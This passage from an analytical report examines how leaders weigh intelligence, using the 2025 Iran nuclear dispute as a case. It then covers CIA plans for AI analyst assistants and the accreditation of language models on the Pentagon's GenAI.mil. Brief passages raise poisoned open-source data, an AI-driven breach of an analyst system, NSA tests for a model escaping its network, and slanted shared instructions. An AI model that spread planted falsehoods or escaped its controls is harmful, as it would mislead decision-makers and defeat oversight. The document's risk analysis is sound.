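On March 25, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*). She testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons"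 and that Iranians were discussing such weapons more openly. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, by the fact-checking group FactCheck.org, includes her full remarks on Iran.

Israel attacked Iran in June. On June 17, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied, as Axios' *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (2025) reported. He added that he thought Iran had been "very close" to having a weapon. The Washington Examiner's *Trump at odds with Gabbard and intelligence community on Iran’s nuclear pursuit* (2025) noted that this matched Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's reason for attacking. This does not prove that Netanyahu persuaded him.

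Gabbard told CNN that she and the president were "on the same page". An official in her office argued that a country can be very close to a weapon without building one. Vice President JD Vance suggested that the March testimony was out of date because "a lot has changed" since then. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told FactCheck.org that, as of the previous week, US intelligence still believed Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

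On June 20 a reporter asked Trump what intelligence he had that Iran was building a nuclear weapon, given that his agencies had no evidence of it. He answered that the intelligence community and Gabbard were wrong. She then accused the media on X of taking her testimony out of context and wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly" (quoted in Fox News' *Trump says Tulsi Gabbard ‘wrong’ about Iran not having nuclear weapon capabilities*). The next day the United States struck three nuclear sites in Iran.

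Gabbard's two statements can both be true, because the one in March concerned Iran's intentions and the one in June its capability. "Very close" was also vague. An American general told senators on June 10 that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in roughly a week. Kimball said a crude device would take several more months, while Sherman (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported estimates of months to two years for a bomb ready to launch. These are all estimates of capability, so they are consistent with the judgement that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon.

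But when a reporter put the agencies' view to Trump, he said it was wrong. He did not say that he accepted their judgement about Iran's decision and was more worried about its uranium. The country's most senior intelligence official had delivered the agencies' assessment, and Trump still ordered an attack. A similar disagreement arose over the war that began in February 2026. In CBN's *Tulsi Gabbard Resigns as Director of National Intelligence* (2026), the Associated Press reported that Gabbard had told senators Iran was not rebuilding its nuclear capability, while Trump said the war was needed to stop an imminent threat.

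### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* and her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* compare three explanations of how governments decide what an adversary intends. One is that observers watch for costly actions, such as withdrawing troops from a foreign war, because a state with hostile plans would be less likely to take them. Another is that observers look for changes in military strength. Yarhi-Milo proposed the third, selective attention. She expected leaders to rely on their own theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. She expected intelligence services, which spend much of their effort counting weapons, to infer intentions from what they count.

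Yarhi-Milo tested these explanations on American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. In more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, she found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, summarized Yarhi-Milo's view that leaders often set aside their own experts' evaluations in favor of what they learn in person. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the leaders or the intelligence services had judged the adversary correctly, so her results are no reason to assume that the services are usually right.

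Her work draws on Robert Jervis, who argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people can draw different conclusions from the same action because they have different beliefs about what such actions indicate. Yarhi-Milo applies this to reassuring behavior. An official who already considers an adversary hostile may dismiss a concession as a trick or a response to economic trouble, while a less suspicious colleague takes it as a sign of peaceful intentions.

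Earlier beliefs can reasonably affect how people read new evidence, up to a point. Suppose one leader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an adversary is building a weapon, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both receive a report that is four times as likely to appear if there is no weapon program. By the rules of probability, the suspicious leader should now put the chance at about 69 percent and the other at about 6 percent. They still disagree, but both have lowered their estimates. If the suspicious leader instead decides that the report is an enemy deception, he stays at 90 percent, and no similar report will change his mind.

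CIA analysts reasoned in much this way about Iraq's aluminum tubes. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and Iraq said they were for rockets. Analysts called that explanation a "cover story" for a nuclear program. They also inferred Iraq's intentions largely from equipment and gave little thought to its politics, which fits Yarhi-Milo's account of intelligence services. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles to escape sanctions but kept up the confusion about them to look strong.

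Her account fits the Iranian case less neatly. In 2025 it was the agencies that made a judgement about a leader's decision, while Trump's defenders pointed to the uranium stockpile. There is also no public evidence that a personal impression of Iran's leaders shaped Trump's view. The case more closely matches her broader finding that a leader may keep his own view of an adversary when his intelligence service disagrees.

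Both assessments reached the top of the government, so access alone cannot explain why their effects were so different. Leaders and analysts used the false claim about Iraq, which fitted their expectations, but the president rejected the judgement about Iran, which contradicted his view. Two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Leaders may take warnings more seriously than reassurances because they fear missing a threat, and they may also remember Iraq and have less faith in the agencies. But both cases suggest that a false report is most likely to influence a leader when it confirms an existing suspicion. Curveball never needed to meet an American leader, because analysts who expected to find hidden weapons passed his story to their superiors. Analysts could do the same with a false warning from an AI system that the leader had never used.

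## The CIA's AI-written report and the AI assistants planned for its analysts

On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in Washington that the agency had recently used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. He said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He expected every platform the agency's analysts use to have AI "co-workers" within about two years. He also expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

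The assistants Ellis described would work with analysts every day and help write the judgements that leaders receive, so an assistant's errors could enter those judgements at the same point as Curveball's did.

### Conflicting accounts of the report

Accounts of the report differ on how large a role AI played. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, hosted the conference, and its summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called the document the CIA's first "AI-assisted" report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* said the agency had used AI to "generate" it. A Politico article, which Simple News Channel (2026) republished, described the report as "autonomous", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cited Politico but called it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA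 creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, had the boldest headline, although its text said only that the report "may be" the first of its kind.

None of these accounts quotes the words Ellis used to describe the report, and the accounts may be compatible. If a machine wrote every word but people chose the question, selected the documents, checked the text and decided who received it, one journalist could fairly call the report "AI-assisted" and another could say that no human wrote it.

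The term "intelligence report" is ambiguous too. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), by a technologist who heard the speech, called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits foreign sources. The other accounts do not mention the directorate. If this detail is right, the AI may have written up raw information without assessing it, as the officer did with the railway clerk's note. Politico treated the report as part of the agency's analytic work, which would make the report more significant.

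The accounts do not identify the report's subject, the model that wrote it, or who checked or read it. Ellis's announcement therefore shows that the CIA was willing to let AI write a report, but not that anyone relied on it. Politico wrote that the CIA had "tested" the 300 projects, and its examples were translation and processing large datasets. The number of tests does not show how many succeeded or how many related to judging an adversary.

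Ellis said the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a longer version of the Defense One article, adds that people would still be part of the process. But their role could shrink. Legal Tech Monitor expected a move from a "human-in-the-loop", who typically approves each output, to a "human-on-the-loop", who supervises the system and steps in when something looks wrong. If an officer had ten agents that each wrote thirty summaries a day, an eight-hour shift would allow about a minute and a half to check each summary, which is enough time to notice a strange sentence but not to read the reports behind it.

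### Osiris and the products made from satellite images

The CIA was using language models well before Ellis's speech. Fortune (2024) reported that the intelligence agencies were hurrying to adopt AI because they feared being overwhelmed by data, but that officials considered the technology brittle and poorly suited to work full of deception. William Burns, then the CIA's director, had written that analysts needed models that could process huge amounts of published and secretly acquired information.

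One of the CIA's earlier tools, Osiris, works with open-source intelligence, which comes from published or commercially available material. The Cipher Brief describes a system that summarizes large volumes of this material and lets analysts ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. Randy Nixon, who used to run the CIA's open-source office, argued that such advances had made open sources the first place to look for intelligence. According to SCSP's summary, analysts use tools like Osiris to build their own datasets and spot information missing from public disclosures.

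Open sources are a sensible place to start because a mistake there does not expose a secret agent, and an analyst can often look up the original. But if an adversary government plants the same false story on twenty websites, a tool that summarizes the web may report it as widely confirmed. Experts on a panel at the SCSP conference worried that people would trust an AI system's confident answer after somebody had poisoned its data. They suggested using small models trained on specific, vetted datasets to detect such manipulation, although somebody would still have to decide which sources to trust.

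Attackers may also break into the system itself. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026) summarizes a Nextgov report about a cyberattack on an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts used to examine open-source intelligence. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an AI program that searches networks for weaknesses. Officials said they had resolved the disruption and it had not affected classified systems. The summary does not name the system, so it may not have been Osiris, and it contains no evidence that the attackers altered anything the analysts read. The incident does show that people who write classified assessments may also use systems outside the classified networks.

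The Cipher Brief also claims Osiris proved that AI platforms are beginning to let policymakers query intelligence themselves, although it gives no example of a policymaker doing so. A policymaker with this access could receive an answer that no analyst had seen. The agencies would then lose several chances to catch a mistake, including review by managers and comments from other agencies.

The article's claim that AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers comes in a passage about geospatial intelligence, which uses satellite images and other data about places. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) leads this work in the United States, and the passage cites its former director, Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, on how software now does much of the video analysis that people once did by hand. But the article does not attribute the AI-generated products to the NGA or any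 other agency, or mention whether they carried a label.

If software counts the vehicles in a photograph, a skeptical reader can recount them, but no photograph would let the reader check a claim about why the vehicles are there. Success with automatic counts is therefore weak support for letting a machine write about intentions.

### Which of the planned tasks affect the judgement

Ellis described the assistants' work as "basic tasks" and said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That distinction is doubtful, because each task he listed could change what a leader reads in the case of the railway clerk's note.

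| Planned task | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Triage of incoming reports | Whether the analyst sees the return booking |
| Flagging trends | Whether the trains look like part of a longer build-up |
| Drafting key judgements | The conclusion and the stated likelihood of an attack |
| Testing conclusions | Whether the analyst seriously considers an exercise |
| Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards | Whether the product admits that it rests on one source |
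| Editing for clarity | Whether the statement of low confidence survives |

Key judgements are the main conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An assistant does no harm by helping to shorten a conclusion the analyst has already reached. But if the assistant goes first and produces a polished draft saying that an attack is likely, the analyst has to find reasons to delete that judgement rather than reasons to write it. Ellis did not say whether the analyst or the assistant would start, and that choice will greatly affect whether he is right about who does the thinking.

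Testing a conclusion with an AI assistant also directly affects the analyst's judgement. A good assistant might point out that the clerk's facts also fit an exercise, which could prevent a mistake if the analyst had considered only war. But if a poor assistant raises three weak objections, the analyst might easily reject them and become more certain than before. In both cases the record would show that the analyst had tested the conclusion.

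Triage and trend flagging come earlier and affect which evidence analysts see. Suppose 2,000 reports arrive in a day, an analyst can read 200 of them, and 40 contain something important. A tool that puts 38 of those 40 in the analyst's pile has found 95 percent of them, which is probably better than a tired person would do. If the two it misses vary at random, the harm will usually be small. If it always misses dull documents such as freight bookings, it will still find 95 percent, but its mistakes will all make the adversary look more dangerous.

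Comparing drafts with standards has limits, although it sounds like the least worrying of the planned uses. Software can detect that a draft lacks one of Directive 203's probability words, but detecting that several cited reports share one origin is much harder unless the file includes their provenance. If the same model drafts and checks the text, the check is not independent, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the model from detecting it.

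A shared assistant could also spread a political slant. Politico noted that President Trump and CIA Director John Ratcliffe had vowed to remove an alleged left-wing tilt from intelligence work, although Ellis did not explicitly address the subject. In the past, an official who wanted softer or harsher judgements about a country had to influence many analysts and their editors. With an assistant in every platform, a change to one set of instructions could affect all their drafts at once. There is no public evidence that anyone at the CIA has tried this, but the risk is a reason to record who can change the instructions and to let analysts read them.

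### The argument for moving quickly

Ellis based much of his case on China. "Five to ten years ago, China was nowhere near America" in technological innovation, he said, but he no longer believed this. Legal Tech Monitor reported his view that China wants to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. He expected whoever made the best use of AI models to hold "enormous power". An agency that waits for perfect tools could therefore fall behind a rival that uses imperfect ones.

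Ratcliffe gave a fuller account on June 30 at an Amazon Web Services conference. According to the prepared text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), buying a technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months on average, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. The process often lasted three years or longer, and by then the technology was out of date. Ratcliffe said the CIA now wanted to complete most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year.

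Ratcliffe said the CIA "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology" because none exists. He said it would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. He complained that the agency had too often valued "process over speed". He also said that good intelligence would always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

Some of this argument is hard to dispute. A three-year delay would leave analysts with language models several generations old, and slow purchasing does not make an assessment more accurate. Delay can also harm people, because without AI, analysts may miss a warning in a report that nobody has time to read. At the SCSP conference, an intelligence officer from the US Indo-Pacific Command argued that failing to adopt AI carried more risk than adopting it.

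The plan to correct mistakes along the way is more doubtful, because it depends on finding them. Ratcliffe's examples of success included locating Nicolás Maduro for the American troops who captured him in Venezuela, and finding an American airman shot down over Iran. He did not say what part AI had played. In both operations the CIA soon learned whether it had the right place. A judgement that an adversary intends to attack cannot be checked so quickly. If the attack never comes, the judgement may have been wrong, or the adversary may have changed its mind after seeing the defender prepare. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, and a language model could contribute to hundreds of assessments in that time.

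Ratcliffe also announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize the CIA's data and make its separate collections easier to combine. This should help analysts find forgotten reports, and it would let an AI assistant search the collections together. It would also let an intruder or a faulty model do more damage.

### Hopes and doubts in the CIA's journal

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, publishes its authors' own views, which range from enthusiasm to alarm. The most ambitious plan, in *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), resembles Ellis's forecast for the next decade. It describes how AI might develop from a tool into a collaborator and finally a "strategic partner". Grunspan formerly directed the CIA's Digital Futures group, and her co-authors worked there as strategists.

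At first, AI would automate repetitive work and people would verify its output. It would then become a collaborator, combining many kinds of data and "synthesize new data to fill gaps". In the final phase, it would work on its own to monitor world events, help design influence operations and find chances to change an adversary's behavior, while people oversaw it and made the final decisions. AI systems would also manage the flow of information between teams. The authors acknowledge that all this depends on substantial technical advances.

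The proposal to fill gaps with new data is troubling in a threat assessment. If nobody knows whether an adversary has ordered an attack, that gap is one of the most important things a leader can learn. Plausible data generated to fill it would be an assumption, and the analytic standards require analysts to identify it as one. In a database, it could sit beside real reports and look just like them. A system that both wrote assessments and decided which teams received them would have much more influence than a drafting assistant.

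Debora Pfaff, who fears "convincing-but-wrong" hypotheses, considers even today's AI tools different from any that analysts have used before. New sensors and faster computers gave analysts more to read, but people still did the reasoning. A language model can suggest the hypotheses, arrange the evidence and write the explanation, which in her view makes it a co-author. If an analyst asks the same model for possible explanations, then an outline, then objections, it has influenced the question, the argument and the criticism of that argument.

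Pfaff expects effects beyond any one product. Junior analysts may learn less if they put their questions to a model and have fewer discussions with experienced colleagues. Models may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, which would be dangerous when an adversary is planning something unusual. Reviewers would have to judge arguments that came partly from a machine, and an analyst short of time might accept them uncritically. She makes five proposals:

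1. Analysts should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and the analysis of alternatives.
3. Analysts should combine several AI models with human judgement so that they do not all reach the same answer.
4. Agencies should teach analysts about invention, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
5. Agencies should keep audit logs and investigate cases in which AI contributed to a mistaken assessment.

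The first proposal is hard to follow fully, because an analyst who marks every paragraph a model wrote may still forget that the model's list of explanations, produced days earlier, shaped the whole paper. The third could give analysts false confidence, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake. Agreement among three of them about a foreign leader would not be independent confirmation. Ellis also wants to use several suppliers, but the aim is to keep any single company from constraining the CIA. This would make Pfaff's proposal possible but would not ensure that analysts compared the models' answers.

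Her argument is weaker where she claims that AI cannot think. As support, she notes that a language model's output will describe it as unable to generate new knowledge. This is poor evidence, since training shapes that answer like any other. Her proposals do not depend on the claim. If models did reason well, analysts would have even more reason to know which parts of an argument came from them.

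Martin defines intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign government's deliberations themselves, so they ask an intelligence service to observe the world and make sense of it for them. An analyst who asks a model to summarize fifty reports delegates part of that work again, and the leader, who agreed to trust the agency's experts, may not know this. The analyst can at least open the fifty reports, but a leader with a one-page article and a ten-minute briefing has almost no way to check the summary.

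Edmondson examines what happens when this becomes routine. The pressures he describes come from the design of digital systems and "rarely manifest as immediate error". Suppose two analysts write about the clerk's trains. One submits a clear forecast within an hour, and the other takes two days to explain why the evidence cannot support one. If managers keep choosing the first kind of work, analysts will learn to produce it, even if no paper contains a false statement. This is a serious problem for Ratcliffe's plan to correct errors as they appear. Edmondson proposes making the analyst's posture an explicit choice, which might mean deciding at the start whether a question needs a quick or a slow answer. His article is an argument, however, and the CIA has published no measurements showing whether its analysts are changing in this way.

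Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees the greater danger in changing too little. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. He proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence", along with new investments and policies, and wants to rethink the craft of intelligence as a whole. This is compatible with much of what Pfaff wants. If the CIA simply adds an assistant to the old process, analysts will get drafts faster but won't have more time or better records for checking them. A redesigned process could provide both if its designers value checking as much as output.

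### Citing and labelling what the machine contributed

Analysts have established ways to cite an intercepted call or a recruited source, but not a paragraph from a language model. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that CIA analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. He reportedly raised questions about sourcing, confidence, how to separate machine synthesis from human judgement, and the standards for using AI-generated text in finished intelligence. If those questions were still open, the CIA had promised AI assistants to all its analysts before deciding how to tell readers about their use.

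A language model is not a source in the same sense as the clerk, because it never saw the trains. The analyst should cite the clerk's report so that readers know where the information came from. An analyst who read only a model's summary of the report should disclose that too. The analyst should also replace any words the model added or take responsibility for them.

Labels can also be too broad to be useful. "AI-assisted" could mean that software corrected the spelling, or that it chose the evidence and wrote the conclusion. Once every CIA platform includes an assistant, nearly every product could carry the label and readers would soon ignore it. Readers might learn more from a note that a model had drafted the second key judgement from eleven reports, and that the analyst had read four of them. A 2024 federal rule on warning readers dealt with analysis produced by AI alone, so it does not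 clearly cover a product like this one.

Another difficulty is that an AI system's answers may not be repeatable. The podcast Intel at the Edge has a chapter on repeatability and another on whether analysts can cite AI in their products at all. A model usually chooses among several likely continuations, so the same question can produce a different answer an hour later. The answer may also change if the supplier updates the model or new documents enter the archive. A reviewer who repeats the analyst's question may therefore never see the answer the analyst used. To make a citation checkable, the agency would have to save the answer itself, the prompt, the model's version and the retrieved documents.

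Some former officials would put the main safeguard later, before a product leaves the agency. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the SCSP conference that analysts should experiment widely without exposing "unrefined outputs" to policymakers. This would keep obvious inventions away from leaders. It offers less protection against a judgement that began with a model's misreading, because careful editing could make that judgement look refined without correcting the error.

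The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished document with a searchable, auditable log of the analyst's work, including rejected explanations and doubts about each source. Such a log might have kept the 2002 fabrication notice attached to the Iraqi defector's report. It would help less if a model filled it with alternatives that nobody had seriously considered. A president would not have time to read the log, so somebody would still have to choose the few doubts that fit on one page, and an assistant that edits for clarity could easily remove them.

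## GenAI.mil and how language models are approved for military networks

GenAI.mil is the website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. By September 1, 2026, it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Pentagon has announced each new model and the kind of data it may handle, so GenAI.mil is a good case for studying what officials check before approving a model.

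GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but is not secret. The railway clerk's note would be classified, so nobody could lawfully paste it into the platform. An analyst could still ask the platform for published news about the same border town.

### From NIPRGPT to 1.7 million users

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the military's unclassified network in June 2024. It gained 80,000 users in three months and had 700,000 before the Pentagon shut it down to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

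Pentagon officials give a much lower starting figure. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. His deputy, James Mazol, gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier. Perhaps the officials counted only regular users and the magazine counted everyone who had ever logged in. The 1.7 million figure is 21 times the officials' baseline but less than two and a half times NIPRGPT's total.

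Staff also had little choice about using GenAI.mil. Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that he expected everyone to log in and use AI every day. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that a Navy memorandum ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil by April 30, 2026. The user counts therefore partly reflect compliance with instructions. Officials announced these counts at conferences and in press releases such as *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon).

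| Date in 2026 | Number | What officials said they were counting |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Over 1 million | Unique users |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | Discrete users |
| May 1 | Over 1.3 million | People who had used the platform |
| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| August 31 | Over 1.7 million | Unique users |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |

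The June figure came from Michael. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quoted his words about daily use but described the 1.5 million only as personnel using the platform. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called them daily users, which is very unlikely to be right. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that Mazol put near-daily use at half a million in September. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 each since the launch, or one every four days. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure larger than the total he had given for the platform's whole history. The two officials may have counted different things.

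Staff have also built agents, which on GenAI.mil are assistants customized for a particular task. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that staff had made 100,000 in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). By May 1 the Pentagon claimed "hundreds of thousands". CDO Magazine counted 870,000 agent sessions that month, so even if there were only 100,000 agents, they averaged fewer than nine sessions each, and many were probably experiments.

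MeriTalk described a Pentagon team that works with military units to build agents on GenAI.mil and other platforms. During the soccer World Cup, one agent cut the time needed for a "spot report", a short first account of an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Spot reports can later become evidence in a threat assessment.

Planning documents can contain judgements about an adversary too. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, according to Pentagon testimony cited by Military Times, while a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months. An operations order usually begins with the situation, including the enemy's capabilities and likely actions. The staff therefore gets used to having a model help describe the enemy, even though the enemy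 in an exercise may be fictional.

### How a system gets an authority to operate

Most federal systems have gone through a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The Pentagon announced a faster replacement in September 2025, with more automation and continuous monitoring. The older framework is still the clearest guide to who does what:

1. The office that will run the system, known as its owner, applies. It describes the system and rates the harm that would follow if outsiders read the data, altered them or blocked access to them.
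2. The owner uses that rating to choose security controls from a federal catalog, which covers matters such as logins, encryption and activity records.
3. Engineers put the controls in place, and an assessor tests whether they work.
4. The owner submits a security plan, the assessor's findings and a schedule for fixing the remaining weaknesses.
5. A senior manager called the authorizing official decides whether the system is useful enough to justify the remaining risk. If so, this official signs the authority to operate, often with conditions and an expiry date.
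6. The owner keeps monitoring the system and seeks a new decision if it changes substantially.

Security specialists call the second kind of harm in step 1 a loss of "integrity", meaning that somebody has changed or destroyed data without permission. The term doesn't cover false answers from a language model. If an intruder edits a stored report so that sixty vehicles become six hundred, the system has lost integrity. If a model instead reads the correct report and writes "six hundred" in its summary, every security control may have worked as planned.

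The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets a cloud company have its service assessed once against a common standard instead of going through a full security review at every agency. Agencies can reuse the evidence from that assessment, but each still decides whether to accept the risk of using the service. FedRAMP High, the highest of the program's traditional grades, is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe damage. FedRAMP does not cover classified data.

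The Pentagon adds its own requirements and grades clouds by impact level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's networks, reviews a cloud and can authorize it for one of these levels.

| Impact level | Data it permits | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Sensitive unclassified information | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| IL6 | Information up to secret | Covered by the agreements of May 2026 |
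| IL7 | The most highly classified information; a "semi-official term", according to Breaking Defense | Covered by the agreements of May 2026 |

An office that puts a new application on an approved cloud can reuse existing evidence about things such as the data center's locks and guards, and then has to show only that its own additions are secure. Google Cloud (2025) said that Gemini for Government runs on a commercial cloud that already had FedRAMP High and IL5 authorization, which gave Google a head start when GenAI.mil opened.

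Even within the Pentagon, an approval can't always be reused. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns, although the Air Force was running it for hundreds of thousands of people. An Army technology official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army wanted rules in place before it moved from experiments to regular use. An IL5 approval also can't simply carry over to secret work, which Michael said needs a separate cloud that is cut off from other systems and far more heavily defended.

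Intelligence agencies approve their own systems. Under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the head of each agency is responsible for the risk on its networks and appoints the officials who accept it. The agencies are supposed to use one another's security assessments where they can, but the Pentagon's approval of ChatGPT for unclassified work does not make it available to CIA analysts. The CIA also has to protect people like the railway clerk, who could die if their names leaked. Ratcliffe's complaint that security assessments took at least nine months was about this separate process.

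All these grades depend on correct labels for the data, and language models make labelling harder. At the conference MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagined a system that reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. If someone asked it which units will struggle in the next 60 days, it could produce a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, but the problem is real, and an adversary would value such a list. The Pentagon also wants AI to help label data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) described an October memorandum that ordered a small trial within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials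 have always made.

### ChatGPT's route onto the platform

The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* reported the announcement and listed xAI's model Grok as already on the site. But staff could not use either model until August 31, almost seven months after the announcement. In June 2026, an OpenAI official still expected a launch in early July.

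Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) has the fullest account of what happened in between. It relies on one unnamed former defense official who had taken part in tests of this kind and called the work "arduous". The team first had to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model would draw on, and anticipate what people would ask. DISA built this environment while the NSA looked for ways attackers might break in or the model might get out.

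The second of those NSA tasks is unusual because ordinary programs can have flaws that let an intruder in, but they aren't expected to move to another network on their own. The former official did not describe how the NSA tested for an escape or what it found, and did not mention any test of whether ChatGPT answers questions about foreign armies correctly. Accuracy tests may still have taken place.

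The Department of War announced the result, ChatGPT Mil, as "accredited" for controlled unclassified information at IL5. In the announcement, the department did not name the official who accepted the risk or describe the evidence behind the decision. It recommended the product for "document-heavy" work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Under Navy guidance, users cannot enter personally identifiable or health information on GenAI.mil, so even an approved system may not be open to all unclassified data.

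OpenAI's main promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) were that data would stay inside the government's environment and that the company would not use them to train its public or commercial models. It also said that safeguards in the model and the platform would "promote robustness and reliability", but gave no error rates. An outsider could in principle audit the promises about data, but the claim about reliability is too vague to test until somebody specifies the task.

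### The agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies would help deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use". Some of the companies mainly supply computing infrastructure, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms.

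The agreements matter more for threat assessment than anything on the unclassified platform. The Pentagon listed intelligence among the purposes of its AI strategy and said the models would "elevate situational understanding". At these levels a model could read the clerk's note, the satellite analysis and the intercepted calls together.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the companies' AI was approved for these networks. But a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the department gave no dates or prices. A purchase agreement lets a company begin deployment work, but an authorizing official must still decide whether to approve each system. The official release did not state that officials had made these decisions.

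Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full terms in a July letter (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond the phrase about lawful use, and that its only evidence of success was the number of people, prompts and agents on GenAI.mil. Her last question was what internal tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on a given task. That question matters most for an intelligence analyst, and usage figures don't measure accuracy.

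Officials mostly described wider classified use as a future step. In July, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "we're looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). On September 22, Mazol said "we're going to proliferate" the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks and in the most restricted programs.

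Anthropic's Claude was already running on some classified networks as part of the Maven system. The Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, could process secret information but could not reach the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations forces.

CamoGPT's isolation shows a practical problem with moving models to higher levels. When GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon argued that the platform's answers would be reliable because Gemini could check them against Google Search (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). A model on a network without internet access can't do this. It can search classified archives instead, but these contain old mistakes as well as better intelligence. For example, a fabricated report on Iraq stayed in the files without the warning about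 it.

### Whether approval is a reason to believe the answer

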